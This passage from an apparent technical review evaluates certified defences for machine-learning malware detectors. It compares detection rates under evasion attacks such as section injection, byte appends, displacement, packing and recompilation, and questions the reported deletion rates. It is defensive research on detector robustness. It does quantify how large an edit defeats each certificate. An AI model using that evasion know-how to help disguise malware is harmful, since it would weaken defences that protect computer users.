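| Extended gaps between sections | 22.2% | 25.2% | 68.6% | 96.0% (90.4%) |
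| All of these together | 33.0% | 25.0% | 66.0% | 85.2% (81.6%) |

Aligned chunks did best against every attack, although both random methods detected slightly more of the unmodified programs. The order changed with a different network, MalConvGCT, under GAMMA. Masking detected 97.0% and deletion 96.8%, while chunk voting detected 93.0% with 2,048-byte chunks and 94.6% with 512-byte chunks.

The 93.4% certified accuracy in the GAMMA row is possible only if the injected sections were far smaller than the original programs. Gibert and colleagues intended to cap the injected content at twice the size of the original program, but their certified accuracy is zero for a payload as large as the program. On the full test set, it was already down to 86% for a payload half the program's size.

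The low figures for deletion may not apply to RS-Del. Gibert and colleagues write that their deletion detector removes each byte with probability 3%, "as in their original papers". The detectors in the original RS-Del paper delete between 90% and 99.9% of the bytes, and its attack tests use 97%, which keeps 3%. Most likely, someone mistook the share of bytes kept for the share removed.

The two settings give very different detectors. With only 3% of bytes deleted, the detector is plain MalConv with slight noise. A changed byte stays in 97% of the copies, so even a unanimous vote cannot certify robustness to a single edit.

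The published running times suggest that the experiment did use a 3% deletion rate, as described. On whole files, MalConvGCT took 0.045 seconds longer per file than MalConv. Over 20 copies, that gap should grow to about 0.9 seconds if 3% of each file is deleted, but should be about 0.03 seconds if 97% is deleted. The measured gap between the deletion versions was 1.05 seconds. The time spent making the copies cannot explain the gap, because both detectors have to make the same 20.

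Clean accuracy results support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Deletion raised MalConv's accuracy on the BODMAS test set from 97.0% to 98.1%. In Huang and colleagues' tests, deleting 97% of bytes lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on Sleipnir2 and by almost 7 on VTFeed.

A 97% deletion rate would also fit the running times if the code padded each shortened copy back to full length before classifying it. Only the code can show which rate was used. On the evidence in the paper, a literal 3% is more likely, and the fall to 73.8% should not count as a result about RS-Del.

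Even with the corrected rate, adding 10,000 bytes would not be a certified change, because the limit at 97% is 22 edits. The correction might not improve detection much either, since RS-Del did worse than plain MalConv against the slack-space attack on Sleipnir2 in Huang and colleagues' own tests.

### What resistance beyond the radius is worth

A certificate gives a lower limit on the share of programs that withstand every attack of a given size. Testing one attack gives an upper limit, because a better attack might fool the classifier on more of them. For aligned chunks with 10,000 added bytes, the limits are 95.4% and 95.8%, so a stronger attack could lower the share by at most 0.4 points, though the missing vote in the published margin for insertions might widen this range a little. For RS-Del against white-box displacement on Sleipnir2, the lower limit is zero for a typical attack and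 the upper limit is about 43% of the detected programs.

Several results suggest that the upper limits in these studies are too high. In Gibert and colleagues' tests, MalConv detected 33.0% of the programs under the combined attack and 22.2% under the attack that only extends gaps between sections. The combined attack can also extend those gaps, so it should fool MalConv at least as often. Its search probably ended too early to use the extra options, since it ran for at most 50 steps with a population of only ten files.

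The genetic algorithm is also weak when it appends bytes. Adding 10,000 bytes with it lowered plain MalConv's detection rate by only nine percentage points. When Saha and colleagues used gradients to append about the same number, they fooled their MalConv on 82.5% of programs. The two experiments used different networks and files, and part of the genetic algorithm's payload went into slack space, but a gap this large is hard to explain unless the attacks also differed in strength. Gibert and colleagues themselves note that the genetic algorithm is less effective than gradients here.

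Results can also change when the same group repeats an experiment. In 2023, Gibert and two colleagues reported that masking detected 78.8% of programs after GAMMA, in the setting hardest for MalConv. In the 2024 tests, with 20 copies instead of 100 and a different configuration of the attack, masking detected 24.2%, slightly fewer than plain MalConv. Masking at a rate of 20% has no certificate, so its detection rate has no guaranteed minimum.

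The three studies also differ in how far they adapted their attacks to voting defenses. Huang and colleagues adapted theirs the most, giving the attacker gradients of the averaged scores. Saha and colleagues computed gradients through the individual chunk networks, but did not test an attacker who spreads changes over enough chunks to win a majority. Their 10 KB append can affect at most two chunks, so the proof already guarantees that it fails on programs with a large vote lead.

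Gibert and colleagues' search can attack any detector that returns a score. For chunk voting, the score is presumably the share of malicious votes, which changes only when a whole chunk changes its label. In a program with 500 chunks, most mutations would leave the score unchanged and give the search almost no guidance. An attack that used the scores of the individual chunks would be a better test. It could still gain only the few points between the two limits for payloads within the certified budget. Nobody has measured how much more it could achieve with payloads beyond that budget.

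Resistance to attacks beyond the certified radius is still useful to someone who runs a detector, because many attackers reuse existing tools. RS-Del stopped almost all the displacement and slack-space files made against MalConv. But this protection lasts only until attackers adapt, whereas certificates are meant to hold even when they do.

### Attack results from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments mostly use the same attack families. The smallest payload in Gibert and Manya's 2025 tests is 10% of the program's size, or 25,000 bytes for a 250 KB program. That is about 180 times RS-Del's typical radius but well within the certified budget of aligned chunks. In those tests, chunk voting broke down at the payload size where its certificates reach zero, so here the proof is a good guide to where the defence fails.

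Attacks that only rewrite instructions look weaker so far. Instruction replacement evaded Saha and colleagues' MalConv on 18% of programs. When Giri and colleagues ran malware through a rewriting engine in 2026, their feature-based detector caught as much of it as before. So although scattered edits are the hardest change for chunk voting to certify, on their own they are one of the less successful attacks in practice. Displacement, which combines scattered edits with added bytes, was far more successful.

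In the 2025 tests by Gimenez and colleagues, ordinary decision trees on hand-picked features also withstood almost every attack, although the trees have no certificate. This result is again only an upper limit on their robustness.

*Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) studies the trade-offs between accuracy, efficiency and robustness in detectors built from several components. If such a system raises an alarm whenever any component does, a certificate for one component's malicious label also holds for the whole system. If a later component can overrule the alarm, the attacker can target that component instead, and the certificate no longer guarantees an alarm.

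### Packing and recompilation

Huang, Saha, Gibert and their colleagues did not test packing, a common way to disguise malware. A packer stores the program in compressed or encrypted form and adds a short piece of code that restores it in memory. If a 250 KB program shrinks to 100 KB, at least 150,000 bytes must be deleted, so the edit distance is between 150,000 and 250,000. Packing also removes nearly all the original chunks, so voting on them cannot help.

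The detector may still label the packed file malicious, for example because it has learned to recognise the unpacking code. Any certificate then covers only small changes to the packed file. It gives no guarantee for a new version that the attacker makes by packing the program again with different settings. A detector that labelled every packed file malicious would avoid this problem but would raise false alarms, since developers of legitimate software also use packers.

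Recompiling a program from source changes less of it than packing does but spreads the changes more widely. The compiler may choose different instructions and registers, and it may reorder functions, which alters the addresses in every jump between them. Text strings and images can survive unchanged, but in a 250 KB program with 100 KB of code, altering 138 bytes, or about one in every 700 bytes of code, is enough to exceed RS-Del's limit at a deletion rate of 99.5%. Aligned chunks are no safer, because altering one byte in each of 151 chunks is enough to overturn a vote of 400 to 100.
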